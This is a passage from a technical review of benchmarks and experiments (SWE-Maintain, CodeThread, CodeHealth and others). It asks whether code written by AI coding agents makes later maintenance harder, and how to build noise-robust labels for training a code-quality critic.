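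Broken tests are a more promising source of labels. Most models avoided breaking any previously passing test in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. Each break has a date, and a laboratory can trace it to the change that caused it.

The two benchmarks also expose a critic to different faults in agents' code. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents write bloated programs when they start from scratch. In *SWE-CI*, successful patches from all 20 models tended to change fewer lines than the human developers' patches, which Chen and colleagues interpret as too little investment in structure. A critic that learned to favour brevity from the bloated programs might well approve of a small patch that neglects the structure of a mature repository.

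### Structural checks in Needle in the Repo

A laboratory could check the structure of the code immediately instead of waiting for later changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 21 small C++ programs for *Needle in the Repo*, each with a request that an agent can satisfy either by following the existing design or by taking a tempting shortcut. The agent passes only if its code passes hidden tests of behaviour and a hidden script finds no shortcut.

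In one case, the agent has to extend a function that adds numbers so that it works on more types of number. It can write a single general definition (a template, in C++) or copy the function once per type. Both versions pass the tests, but the script rejects the copies. The agent made copies in 17 of the 23 combinations of model and setup. In another case, the program can already check search filters, and the agent has to make it accept filters in a new format. The script searches for signs that the agent wrote a second checker, such as number-parsing commands outside the files where they belong.

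Of 483 attempts, 36.2% passed and another 13.3% (64) passed the tests but failed the structural check. The paper's text gives 17 copied functions, while its table of cases gives 13. The text is probably right, because the table's counts of such failures add up to only 32.

These labels take little effort to produce and are available immediately, but they are opinions about design. Zhu and colleagues validated each script against good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, which establishes that the script detects the design they had in mind. They did not measure how much work that design saves. The scripts fail both the copied functions and the duplicated filter checker. With the copied functions, supporting a fifth type of number takes one more line. The general definition is nicer, but a critic trained on this case would learn to penalise a flaw that takes the next programmer about ten seconds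 to handle. The duplicated filter checker could cause much more work, since someone will eventually fix a bug in one checker and forget the other.

Eleven of the 21 cases have several steps, and the agent must build each step on the code from the previous one. Pass rates were 53.5% on single-step cases and 20.6% on multi-step ones. Zhu and colleagues found that early design mistakes caused failures in some cases, but a drop of this size could occur even if early code had no effect on later work. If every step were an independent task with a 53.5% chance of success, an agent would get through two steps 29% of the time and three steps 15% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also ran each combination only once per case, so nobody can tell a consistently bad design from bad luck.

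### Why a raw later pass rate misleads

The simplest way to get a label from any of these benchmarks would be to take each snapshot and note whether the next step passed. This mixes up the quality of the code with the difficulty of the request. Suppose design A of the search tool is worse than design B for both of two possible requests:

| Next request | Pass rate from A | Pass rate from B |
|---|---|---|
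| Add a language | 30% | 50% |
| Add an output format | 80% | 90% |

If A happens to come before the output format and B before the new language, their later pass rates are 80% and 50%, and a critic trained on those labels learns to rate A as the better design. Collecting more runs of the same kind would only make the critic more confident. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) raises the same objection to measuring inherited cost from a single sequence of tasks, and *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) raises it against comparisons between different tasks in ordinary benchmarks.

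It helps to write the result of a later run as a sum:

Y = code quality + ease of the request + skill of the maintainer + luck.

If the same maintainer handles the same request on two snapshots, subtracting one result from the other cancels the two middle terms. In the table, B is ahead of A by 20 points on one request and 10 on the other, an average of 15. Real results don't add up this neatly, and the gap between A and B depends on the request, as it does here, so a laboratory needs several shared requests, not just one.

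Inherited test failures, where tests of earlier behaviour already fail in the code a later task starts from, can also make strict results misleading. If the search tool has mishandled accented characters since the first checkpoint, every later strict result will be a failure, and a critic trained on those results might rate the code as impossible to extend when it has one small bug. Discarding every snapshot that has a failing test would also be a mistake. At GPT 5.5's strict rate, that would remove about 85% of the snapshots, and the rest would come mostly from easy problems.

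Labeling also requires a rule for runs that stop early. When an agent crashes partway through a problem, Orlanski and colleagues give it zero for all the remaining checkpoints, which is reasonable for ranking agents. Used as labels, however, those zeros would count requests the agent never attempted as failures. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending a web application they built themselves, also treats what happens after a failed step as a design choice that arises in every sequential benchmark.

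### From runs to labels

The following procedure deals with most of these problems. The search tool after its first request serves as the example.

1. Freeze the snapshot. Save the files and the installed software, and delete the conversation that produced them, so that later maintainers see only what the critic will see. Run all the existing tests and note which ones already fail.

2. Find an alternative snapshot that meets the same request, such as another model's attempt or a reorganised version of the same code. If one of the two has more working features than the other, the comparison will partly measure that.

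3. Branch into several future changes. Copy both snapshots once for each change and apply each change to a clean copy. For the search tool these might be new languages, a new output format and an option to skip certain folders.

4. Have several maintainers make every change to both snapshots, more than once each, under identical limits on time and money. Three changes, two maintainers and two attempts make 12 runs per snapshot.

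5. For each run, record separately whether the new tests passed, how many previously passing tests broke, and how many tokens the maintainer used.

6. Subtract and average. For any of these measures *c*, the label for snapshot *s* against alternative *s′* is the average of c(s, j, k, r) − c(s′, j, k, r) over all changes *j*, maintainers *k* and attempts *r*.

If the hardcoded version passes 6 of its 12 runs and the version with a general interface passes 8, the label on success is 0.50 − 0.67 = −0.17. The training data should include both this label and the separate results for each change, since the critic's users may expect a different mix of changes. Token counts should be reported alongside success, because an agent that gives up after two minutes uses very few tokens.

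Smaller paired designs of this sort already exist, such as the comparison of agent and human code in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, but no benchmark described here supplies the branches. *SlopCodeBench* has one fixed order of requests per problem, and some requests can't be moved because they depend on earlier ones. The search tool's fourth request, for example, builds on pattern matching added in the third. Someone would have to write the extra requests, preferably without having seen the snapshots. *EvoWeb* has a graph of the dependencies between requests, and a laboratory could use a similar graph to find every possible change from a given snapshot. *ChainSWE* (2026) has a pipeline that builds long chains of bug fixes from existing benchmarks, which would help supply more requests, though fixing bugs strains a design less than adding features does.

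The label depends on the choice of maintainers, including their effort setting. On the Snorkel AI leaderboard, Opus 5.5 costs $0.99 per checkpoint at medium effort and $4.17 at extra-high effort, with strict solve rates of 14.3% and 12.8%. Changing the effort setting alone would therefore change a label in dollars about fourfold, so the setting has to be the same for both snapshots and stored with the label.

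### Noise and price

Coding agents are erratic, and a single run is weak evidence about a snapshot. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average of *n* independent runs has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At *p* = 0.5, the label from one run has a standard deviation of 0.5, because it is either 0 or 1 and always misses the true value by 0.5. Averaging four runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, and averaging 12 reduces it to 0.14. The difference between two 12-run averages has a standard deviation of 0.20, so the gap of 0.17 between the two search tools could easily be luck. With the pass rates in the table of requests above, B really is 15 points better, but if each design had six runs per request, A would still tie with B or beat it about a quarter of the time.

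The bill grows in proportion to the number of runs. GPT 5.5 cost an average of $1.51 per checkpoint in Orlanski and colleagues' tests. At that price, 10,000 snapshots with 12 later runs each would cost

10,000 × 12 × $1.51 = $181,200.

This illustration uses one model's average cost on one benchmark of small Python programs, and it leaves out the cost of making the snapshots and writing the requests. The same 120,000 runs would cost $24,000 at the leaderboard's lowest cost per checkpoint ($0.20) and about $949,000 at its highest ($7.91). Large commercial repositories would probably cost more. Time is less of an obstacle, because at GPT 5.5's average of six minutes per checkpoint, doing the runs a thousand at a time would take about 12 hours.

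Noise in the labels also limits how well a critic can score. The table assumes that true pass rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across snapshots. The third column gives the correlation with the measured labels that a critic would have if it predicted every true pass rate exactly.

| Later runs per snapshot | Standard deviation of the noise at p = 0.5 | A perfect critic's correlation with the labels | Price for 10,000 snapshots |
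|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | $15,100 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.53 | $60,400 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.74 | $181,200 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.95 | $1,510,000 |

For training, it can make sense to do only one or two runs on each of a large number of snapshots, because a model fitted to many noisy labels averages out much of the noise. For testing, a few hundred snapshots should get dozens of runs each, because a correlation of 0.3 on single-run labels could come from a poor critic, or from noisy labels even if the critic is perfect.

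Token counts are less noisy than pass/fail results. GPT 5.5's cost per checkpoint averaged $1.51 with a standard deviation of $0.81, including the variation between easy and hard requests. An average over 12 runs on comparable work would typically be within about 15% of the true average. A critic could learn from small differences in effort long before they showed up as failures.

More runs can't make up for a shortage of different problems. Ten thousand snapshots from the 36 problems in *SlopCodeBench* would average about 278 per problem, and the benchmark contains only 160 requests to extend existing code. A critic could learn which of the 36 problems lead to code that is hard to work on, then score well on new snapshots from the same problems. To detect this, its developers would have to keep entire problems out of training, which would leave perhaps seven or eight for testing.

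## Paired experiments on whether inherited code predicts later failure

Two experiments from 2026 make paired comparisons. In both, an agent attempts the same later task twice, once starting from human-written code and once from its own, which controls for the task's difficulty. Both teams also checked whether measurable properties of the earlier code could explain which runs failed. Most of these properties predicted very little, and a critic would have to learn from properties like them.

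### CodeThread: agent code against human code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* introduces CodeThread, a way of turning single benchmark tasks into chains of two. Each original task has a real repository, a request such as a bug report, and tests. The procedure has four steps:

1. Delete the bodies of certain functions, keeping their names and arguments.
2. Have a language model describe what the missing code should do, and have an agent write it.
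3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes every test of existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the original request, so that there is something left to do.
4. Give the original request to the same agent twice, once on its own version and once on the developers' version.

Because of the third step, all the agent-written starting code in CodeThread passes the old tests.

The team drew 1,377 suitable tasks in ten programming languages from four benchmarks and tried four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Each model ran once on each version. The team describes the filter in step 3 as keeping a large majority of tasks, but the appendix has results for only 704 of the 1,377 tasks with GLM and 754 with MiniMax, just over half.

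On the tasks shared by all four models, building on agent code lowered the success rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest fall was 13.1 percentage points, from about 45% to 32%, for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro, whose long tasks span several files. Some of the other figures come from too few tasks to mean much. For example, GPT-5's fall of 12.5 points on one benchmark amounts to two of 16 shared tasks.

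Adding up the full counts in the appendix gives a steadier estimate. Agents succeeded in about 53% of attempts on human code and 48% on agent code. The gap was 1 point for GPT-5, between 4 and 5 for Claude and MiniMax, and almost 9 for GLM.

### What predicted the failures in CodeThread

In most pairs the agent either succeeded on both versions or failed on both. It got different results in 454 pairs, and in 64% of those the success was on the human version. After dropping cases with missing data, the CodeThread team had 405 and fitted a logistic regression to them:

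log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + adjustments for model and benchmark.

*P* is the probability that the success was on the human version, and the *x*'s are twelve features of the pair. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds change when that feature increases by one unit, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Available when the first patch is done? |
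|---|---|---|---|
| First patch: cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 | Yes |
| First patch: cognitive complexity (penalises nesting) | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 | Yes |
| First patch: Halstead volume (based on operators and operands) | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 | Yes |
| First patch: lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 | Yes |
| First patch: changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 | Only with the human version to compare |
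| Second patch: lines of code | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 | No |
| Other models' success rate on the task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 | No |

The complexity and length figures are differences between the agent's version and the human one. The other five features had no clear effect. Three of them were also complexity differences, and two measured whether the second patches edited the same places.

None of the four static metrics of the first patch predicted later failure. This agrees with the weak results for erosion in *SlopCodeBench*, and this comparison holds the later task fixed.

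The input and error feature did better, with an odds ratio of 1.83. A language model compared the two versions and flagged cases where the agent had added or removed an input check, silently substituted a default value, or handled errors differently. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48 on whether the case belonged in this group. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70. For example, if the human version in a pair would otherwise have a 55% chance of being the one that succeeded, that chance would be about 69% when the agent had changed the input checks or error handling.

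In one example from the appendix, a Go function handles heartbeats, the regular signals that show a process is still running. When there is no error, the developers' function stores the latest heartbeat. The agent's version returned without storing it, and every old test still passed. The agent's second patch did not fix this, so the program later reported an empty heartbeat date and the test for the new request failed. No complexity formula would have caught the fault, because it lies in what the function does rather than in how complicated the code is.

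Even with all twelve features, the regression had a McFadden R² of only 0.069, where 0 means no improvement over predicting the base rate for every case and 1 means perfect prediction. In a typical case, it raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome from about 52% to 55%. Part of that gain comes from features of the later task and the second patch, which a critic reading the first snapshot would not have.

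The regression also can't show that changed error handling caused the failures. The team followed up 262 pairs in which only the human version led to success and the agent's first patch differed from it in more than style. A language-model judge read both of the agent's patches and the test output. It found that the second patch left the difference unchanged in 86% of cases, but it could trace the failing test to that difference in only 54 of the 262 pairs (20.6%). It judged 74.4% of the failures unrelated to the difference. If all 54 runs had succeeded, the overall gap would have shrunk from about 5 points to about 3.

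### SWE-Maintain: developers' history against the agent's own

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* presents SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode consists of three real changes, in the order the developers made them. An agent attempts all three. It attempts the second and third twice each, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes (Developer-History) and once from code with its own (Agent-History). Each attempt is a fresh session, so only the code carries over.

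The team first replayed the developers' patches to confirm that the earlier tests kept passing, except for a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if any other earlier test fails under Agent-History, the cause is something the agent did or failed to do.

Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of later tasks. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own history (Agent-History), with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 7.2. The loss appeared in all ten combinations of system and model, and grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. To check for luck, the team also compared the two sets of runs at the first change, where the starting code is identical. Agent-History scored 1.8 points higher there, so chance doesn't explain the later loss.

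The gap widened to 14.0 points (33.6% versus 19.6%) when success also required all the earlier tests to pass. One possible explanation is that the agent's code is harder to build on even when it works, which the team calls code debt. The other is that the agent starts from code that is already broken, with inherited test failures that nobody has asked it to fix.

The starting code did in fact fail at least one earlier test in 68% of cases. Splitting the pairs on this point gives:

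| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from own code | Gap | Gap on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the next task is not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

(Success here means that the new task works and every earlier test passes.)

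Part of the 21.9-point gap comes from how failures are counted, since an old failure that nobody repairs counts against every later task. The 7.6-point gap on the new task alone is a real handicap. In one episode, an agent had to add a helper for reading a patch from a string. Its version lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. Next, the agent had to make another part of the library accept strings. It solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

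Some of the inherited failures were obvious. In 28% of these cases the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, and in 26% the failures involved missing names or mismatched function signatures. But even when the inherited code ran and only gave wrong answers, agents were 4.4 percentage points less likely to solve the new task.

Once the starting code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The difference was +2.7 points, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to +6.1, and the SWE-Maintain team concludes that any disadvantage is at most half a point. That limit applies only to the combined measure. For the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of two or three points is still possible. The tasks in this group were also much easier, as the success rates from the developers' code show, so the result is weaker evidence about the code agents write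 when they barely complete a hard task.

### What predicted help and hindrance

Outcomes still differed in 89 of those 619 pairs. In 53, agents succeeded only when starting from their own code, and in 36, only when starting from the developers' code. The team tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, each measured relative to the developers' change: how many extra lines it had, how far it went outside the files the developers edited, how complex the changed code was, how many other parts of the program depended on it, whether it followed the project's history of which code changes together, and whether it touched the functions the next task would need.

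None of the six predicted hindrance, meaning that the agent failed a task when starting from the agent's code but solved it when starting from the developers' code. But with only 36 such cases, the estimates are very imprecise. For a one-standard-deviation increase in extra lines, the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 2.7. Five of the six intervals include 1.83, the odds ratio for the input and error effect in CodeThread.

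The last property on the list, which the team calls future-function alignment, predicted when the agent's own code would help. Among tasks that the agent failed when starting from the developers' code, a one-standard-deviation increase in alignment was associated with 2.2 times the odds of solving them when starting from its own code. When both runs succeeded, the same increase was associated with 14% fewer tokens. This makes sense because an agent has less to search for and change when the relevant function has already been reworked.

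The team computed alignment from the developers' patch for the next task, which, as in the search-tool example, is unknown when the prediction is made. Research on technical debt uses a project's history as a substitute, but the history-based property this team tried, the pattern of code changing together, had no clear effect.

Less complex changes were also associated with more help, but not with less hindrance or fewer tokens. This is the only encouraging result for a static metric of the earlier code in either experiment, and it could be due to chance. Four of the team's 24 intervals excluded zero, and about one would be expected to do so by chance alone.

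### Do the two experiments conflict?

CodeThread's agent code passes the old tests by design. Based on SWE-Maintain's results, agents that inherit this code should do no worse, but they scored about 5 points lower. If the pairs are independent, the margin of error is only about 1.6 points either way, so noise in the averages is not enough to explain the conflict between the two results.

The most likely explanation is behaviour that the old tests do not cover. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated extra tests for AI patches that had passed a popular benchmark, and found that 29.6% of them behaved differently from the developers' patches in some situation. Faults like the missing heartbeat can therefore pass the tests in either experiment, but CodeThread's design makes them more likely to affect later work. It deletes working functions from established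 programs, and developers who were working with the original functions wrote the later request and its tests. SWE-Maintain mostly asks for new or corrected behaviour in small repositories, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python. Its team also checked that later instructions did not depend on how the developers had implemented the earlier changes. This check makes the comparison fairer, but it removes some situations where a small departure from the original would do harm.

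The same sort of fault does appear in SWE-Maintain. One agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developers had defined a replacement for an old Python 2 name once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code from the project used the old name elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests failed on an unrelated task that started from the agent's version. This example seems to conflict with the stated protocol, under which only the agent's own changes carry forward. To predict the failure from the agent's first patch, a critic would have had to guess that someone would use the name again.

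The two experiments also had no models in common. CodeThread's penalty ranged from 1 to 9 points depending on the model, a spread about as wide as the disagreement between the two studies. SWE-Maintain used two inexpensive models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's documentation page for *GPT-5.6 Luna* places it roughly at the level of the company's earlier "nano" models. Neither experiment included a model near the current frontier.

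Both teams ran each case once, which makes individual pairs very unreliable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. They estimated that in five attempts one of the better agents would solve 49.1% of tasks every time and 76.2% at least once, so it would solve 27.1% in some attempts but not others. Two runs of that agent on identical code would therefore disagree on roughly 11% to 14% of tasks. CodeThread's paired runs disagreed on about 18%, and SWE-Maintain's on 14% once the old tests passed. Many of the differences that the two teams tried to explain were probably due to chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis from Bjarnason et al., in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

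Chains of two or three tasks may also be too short for code debt to build up. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% in continuous development, but unrepaired failures could explain the entire drop. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 features that grow over two to ten stages. Agents met the next stage's new requirements 22.6% of the time after a failed stage, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. When every earlier stage had passed, the success rate stayed between about 67% and 78%, with no downward trend at later stages.

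This favours the SWE-Maintain account, with some reservations. Runs that survive several stages come disproportionately from better agents and easier features. The agents also kept their conversation from one stage to the next, so a misunderstanding could persist in that conversation as well as in the code.

### Costs that do not show up as failures

A critic could also predict how much work a change takes, not just whether it succeeds. In SWE-Maintain, the amount of work barely differed between histories. When an agent succeeded from both, it used a median of about 3% more tokens on its own code, and the interval included zero.

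*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* found a somewhat larger difference by varying tidiness instead of authorship. The researchers made six pairs of repositories with the same behaviour, using AI agents either to clean up a messy original or to degrade a clean one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the cleaner version and ten times on the messier one. Its pass rate was about 91% on the cleaner code and 92% on the messier. On the cleaner code it used 7% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

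The effect on token use depended heavily on the task. Cleaner code reduced input tokens by 10.7% for changes that spanned several modules, but increased them by 1.8% for changes centred on one complicated piece of code, probably because the clean-up had spread the same logic over more functions. Individual tasks ranged from 47% fewer tokens to 44% more, and the cleaner version used fewer tokens in 16 of 27. The study comes from SonarSource, whose code-checking product supplied the definition of "clean", so the company had an interest in finding a benefit. Even taken at face value, the result would give a critic a small average signal that would often be wrong for a particular change.

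### Running the old tests first

SWE-Maintain suggests a simple alternative to a learned critic, which is to run the tests from earlier tasks and give a lower score to any snapshot that fails one. This yes-or-no check has an AUC of about 0.88 for predicting whether an agent will finish the next task with all tests passing, based on counts derived from the table of starting code.

That number is inflated. Success includes passing the old tests, so a snapshot that already fails one is almost certain to count as a later failure. Failing the check is also more common on hard projects and with weak agents. The check therefore still predicts the matching Developer-History runs with an AUC of about 0.65, even though those runs never use the code being checked. Anyone who reports that a critic predicts later failure should compare the critic with this check and also measure the critic's accuracy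 separately on snapshots that pass it.

The check also needs good tests. SWE-Maintain's tests were hidden from the agents, and an agent's own tests are a poor replacement. Wang and colleagues found in *FeatureArc* that when a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 52.7% of the time, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, agents never noticed the earlier error. The usual problem was that an agent's tests reflected its own misunderstanding of the request.

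Inheriting code with only a few hidden failures can make an agent much less likely to complete a task. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents unfinished work that other agents had wrongly declared complete. On the tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, the median inherited state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 points lower than when the same agents started from scratch. In one case, an agent reviewed the inherited work, saw the package's tests pass and submitted it without editing a file, although 11 hidden tests were failing. The same agent had passed all 11 when it started from scratch.

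Li and colleagues had agents repeat the same task rather than extend the code with a new one, so their figures don't measure maintenance. But they show that the share of tests passed is a bad measure of how much trouble a snapshot will cause, and that visible tests can miss the trouble altogether. A learned critic could help if it read the request alongside the code and spotted requirements that no test covers. It would then be predicting whether the code is correct, which is a different skill from judging whether working code is well designed.

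### What a learned model might still find

Neither experiment found a static metric that predicts failure for code that already passes its old tests. This counts against critics that rely on complexity or length, but it doesn't rule out a model that reads the code itself. One team tested twelve features and the other tested six, nearly all of them simple counts or overlaps. A model that had seen many programs might notice that a function's callers expect it to store a heartbeat, which no count of branches or lines would show. The label for changed error handling comes closer to this kind of reading, but the judge that produced it was given the developers' version as the correct answer. An ordinary critic would have to infer the intended behaviour from the rest of the repository.

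Both experiments also compare averages for two kinds of author, whereas a critic has to tell individual snapshots apart. Agent code could be as good as human code on average while some agent patches are much worse than others. A fair test would label snapshots with the branching procedure and include only those that pass their old tests.

Noise would have kept the regression's R² low in any case. Suppose that agent authorship either hurts the next task or makes no difference. Then the agent's version did better in 162 of CodeThread's 454 disagreements only by chance. The human version would have done better by chance about as often, which leaves 130 cases with a real cause. A perfect critic could identify those 130 but would have to guess the rest, for a McFadden R² of about 0.24. The regression's 0.069 looks less weak against that ceiling, though it partly reflects features known only after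 the later task.

Repeating the runs would settle much of this. Ten new attempts on each side of the 454 pairs would take 9,080 runs and cost at most about $27,000 at the CodeThread team's limit of $3 per run. Pairs in which the same version consistently outperformed the other would make much better training examples than the original single runs.

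## Observational studies of code scores, merged code and later cost

Running agents repeatedly on matched pairs of snapshots is expensive. Researchers can work at lower cost by mining public repositories, which already hold years of code and a record of every change that followed. But nobody controlled which code received which change, so a score that seems to predict later work may only reflect the size of a file or the habits of a project. Most of the evidence from real repositories has this problem.

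### CodeHealth and the token cost of a review

CodeHealth is a fixed formula from CodeScene, a company that sells code-analysis tools. It scores each file from 1 to 10 based on "code smells", patterns that often go with poor design, such as deeply nested conditions, functions with many branches and duplicated logic. CodeScene calls a file healthy at 9 or above and unhealthy below 4.

The claim that this score tracks later maintenance cost goes back to 2022, when Tornhill and Borg examined 39 proprietary codebases. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in that study spent considerably longer on files with low scores, and that those files contained more defects. The score is therefore associated with the kind of maintenance cost a critic should predict, but this doesn't show that the smells caused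 the delays, because difficult jobs tend to produce both tangled code and slow work. For example, a file that calculates payroll tax in thirty countries would probably score badly and take a long time to change, whoever wrote it.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues asked whether the score also predicts what AI agents spend. They took 465 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging them) from 246 open-source repositories. Coding agents had written all of them, and the projects had merged them. Four reviewing agents then read each pull request for problems with security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth agent fixed whatever they reported. The team ran this procedure once with each of three language models and fitted the following equation separately for each:

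log(tokens) = β₀ + β₁ × CodeHealth + β₂ × log(changed lines) + language + repository.

CodeHealth is the average score of the files the pull request touches, weighted by the number of lines changed in each. The last term gives each repository its own baseline. Each extra point of CodeHealth is associated with a change of 100(e^β₁ − 1) percent in tokens. The team publicly registered the equation and hypothesis before reading any results, although some of the reviewing agents had already started.

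| Model | Tokens per extra point | 95% interval | Typical healthy against typical unhealthy pull request | Tokens per extra point, adjusted for file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −6.1% | −8.6% to −3.4% | −35.0% | −0.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | −4.8% | −8.1% to −1.4% | −28.9% | −2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −3.5% | −6.8% to −0.1% | −21.8% | +1.8% |

The reviewing agents used most of the extra tokens for reading. On low-scoring code, they took more turns and read more text, but wrote about as many comments as on high-scoring code. The result for Qwen is the least reliable. In 103 of the Qwen pull requests, a safeguard stopped a reviewing agent, nearly always because it was stuck in a loop. Without those cases, the estimate is roughly halved and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

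The last column of the table is the most important for a critic. The main equation adjusts for the number of lines a pull request changes but not for the length of the files containing those lines. The median scored file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy group. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues added the total length of the scored files to the equation, the association with CodeHealth disappeared for all three models.

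They interpret this as mediation, meaning that bad design leads to long files, which take more work to read. Their agents could read at most 500 lines per call, so a long file took more calls. They also point out that CodeHealth includes length, both directly and through smells such as overlong functions, so adjusting for length removes part of what the score is supposed to measure.

Another possible explanation is that CodeHealth predicted cost here because it partly measures length. For DeepSeek, each doubling of the lines in the scored files was associated with about 13% more tokens. The median files in the two groups are about four doublings apart, which would mean roughly 63% more tokens. The actual gap between a typical unhealthy and a typical healthy pull request was 54%. Length alone could therefore plausibly account for everything the score predicted, although this is only a rough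 check because one pull request can touch several files.

The two interpretations give the same forecast for a file that nobody reorganises, but they differ once someone tries to raise the score. If bad design is the cause, splitting a 2,000-line file into sensible modules should make later reviews take less work. If only length matters, cutting the file at arbitrary points should work equally well. It is also possible that neither split would help much, because the agent would open five files instead of one. CodeHealth and log file size correlated at about −0.7 in this sample, too strongly for the data to separate their effects. This hardly matters for forecasting alone, because a line count would probably have been enough.

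Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also report that unhealthy code did not come in larger pull requests, and they conclude that keeping pull requests small is no substitute for good code. But they deliberately sampled similar numbers of small, medium and large pull requests at each level of code health, which removed most of any link between health and size from the sample.

The outcome is also narrower than maintenance cost, because it covers the tokens used to review and fix a change that an agent has already written, not those needed for the next change. It is repeatable, however, which gives some support for using token counts as labels. When the team ran 27 of the pull requests three times, about 95% of the variation in DeepSeek's and Sonnet's token use came from differences between pull requests and 5% from differences between runs. For Qwen, the split was about 70 to 30.

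CodeScene had a stake in the outcome. Borg works there, the company provided the scoring tool, and the team says every study it cites in support of CodeHealth has at least one CodeScene author. The team filed its plan in advance, which limits how much this stake could have biased the analysis, and it also published the adjustment that weakens the headline result.

### AI refactoring of 5,000 short programs

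An earlier experiment from CodeScene and Lund University partly controls for program length by using only programs of 60 to 120 lines. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, collected 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems. Half scored 9 or more on CodeHealth and half scored less. The researchers removed the comments and told AI models to refactor each program for maintainability, which means improving its design without changing what it does. Contest problems come with tests, so a refactored program that fails any test counts as broken.

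In this study, unlike in the review study, agents rewrite the code, so it isn't purely observational. But it still compares programs that different people wrote for different problems.

| Model | Programs | Broken, score 9 or more | Broken, score below 9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 5,000 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5,000 | 35.9% | 47.0% | 0.76 |
| GLM-4 32B | 5,000 | 39.9% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
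| Gemma 3 27B | 5,000 | 44.3% | 59.4% | 0.75 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 5,000 | 53.5% | 62.8% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,000 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 0.83 |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.5 | 1,000 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 0.73 |

The five smaller models broke healthy code significantly less often than messy code. For Sonnet and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the difference was not significant. Their ratios fall in the same range as the others, but the intervals are wide (0.61 to 1.12 for Sonnet and 0.41 to 1.31 for Claude Code) because Borg and colleagues gave them only a fifth as many programs. The table therefore doesn't show that strong models are unaffected by messy code. Messy code may raise the risk by a similar proportion for every model, but matter less in practice for a model that seldom breaks anything. Today's models are considerably stronger than any in the table.

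Borg and colleagues also tested a rival predictor that needs no code-quality tool. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, token by token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it always gave the right token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Code with high perplexity is unusual by the model's lights, so it might be harder for the model to edit safely. In fact, perplexity barely differed between healthy and unhealthy programs, and for some models the small difference went the wrong way.

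The researchers then trained small decision trees to predict breakage from CodeHealth, perplexity and line count. All five trees split first on CodeHealth. The researchers describe it as carrying about 3 to 10 times more predictive information than perplexity or line count, but the ratios in their table are only 1.4 to 7.3 for CodeHealth against perplexity. The comparison with line count is unfair because they had already restricted the programs to a narrow range of lengths.

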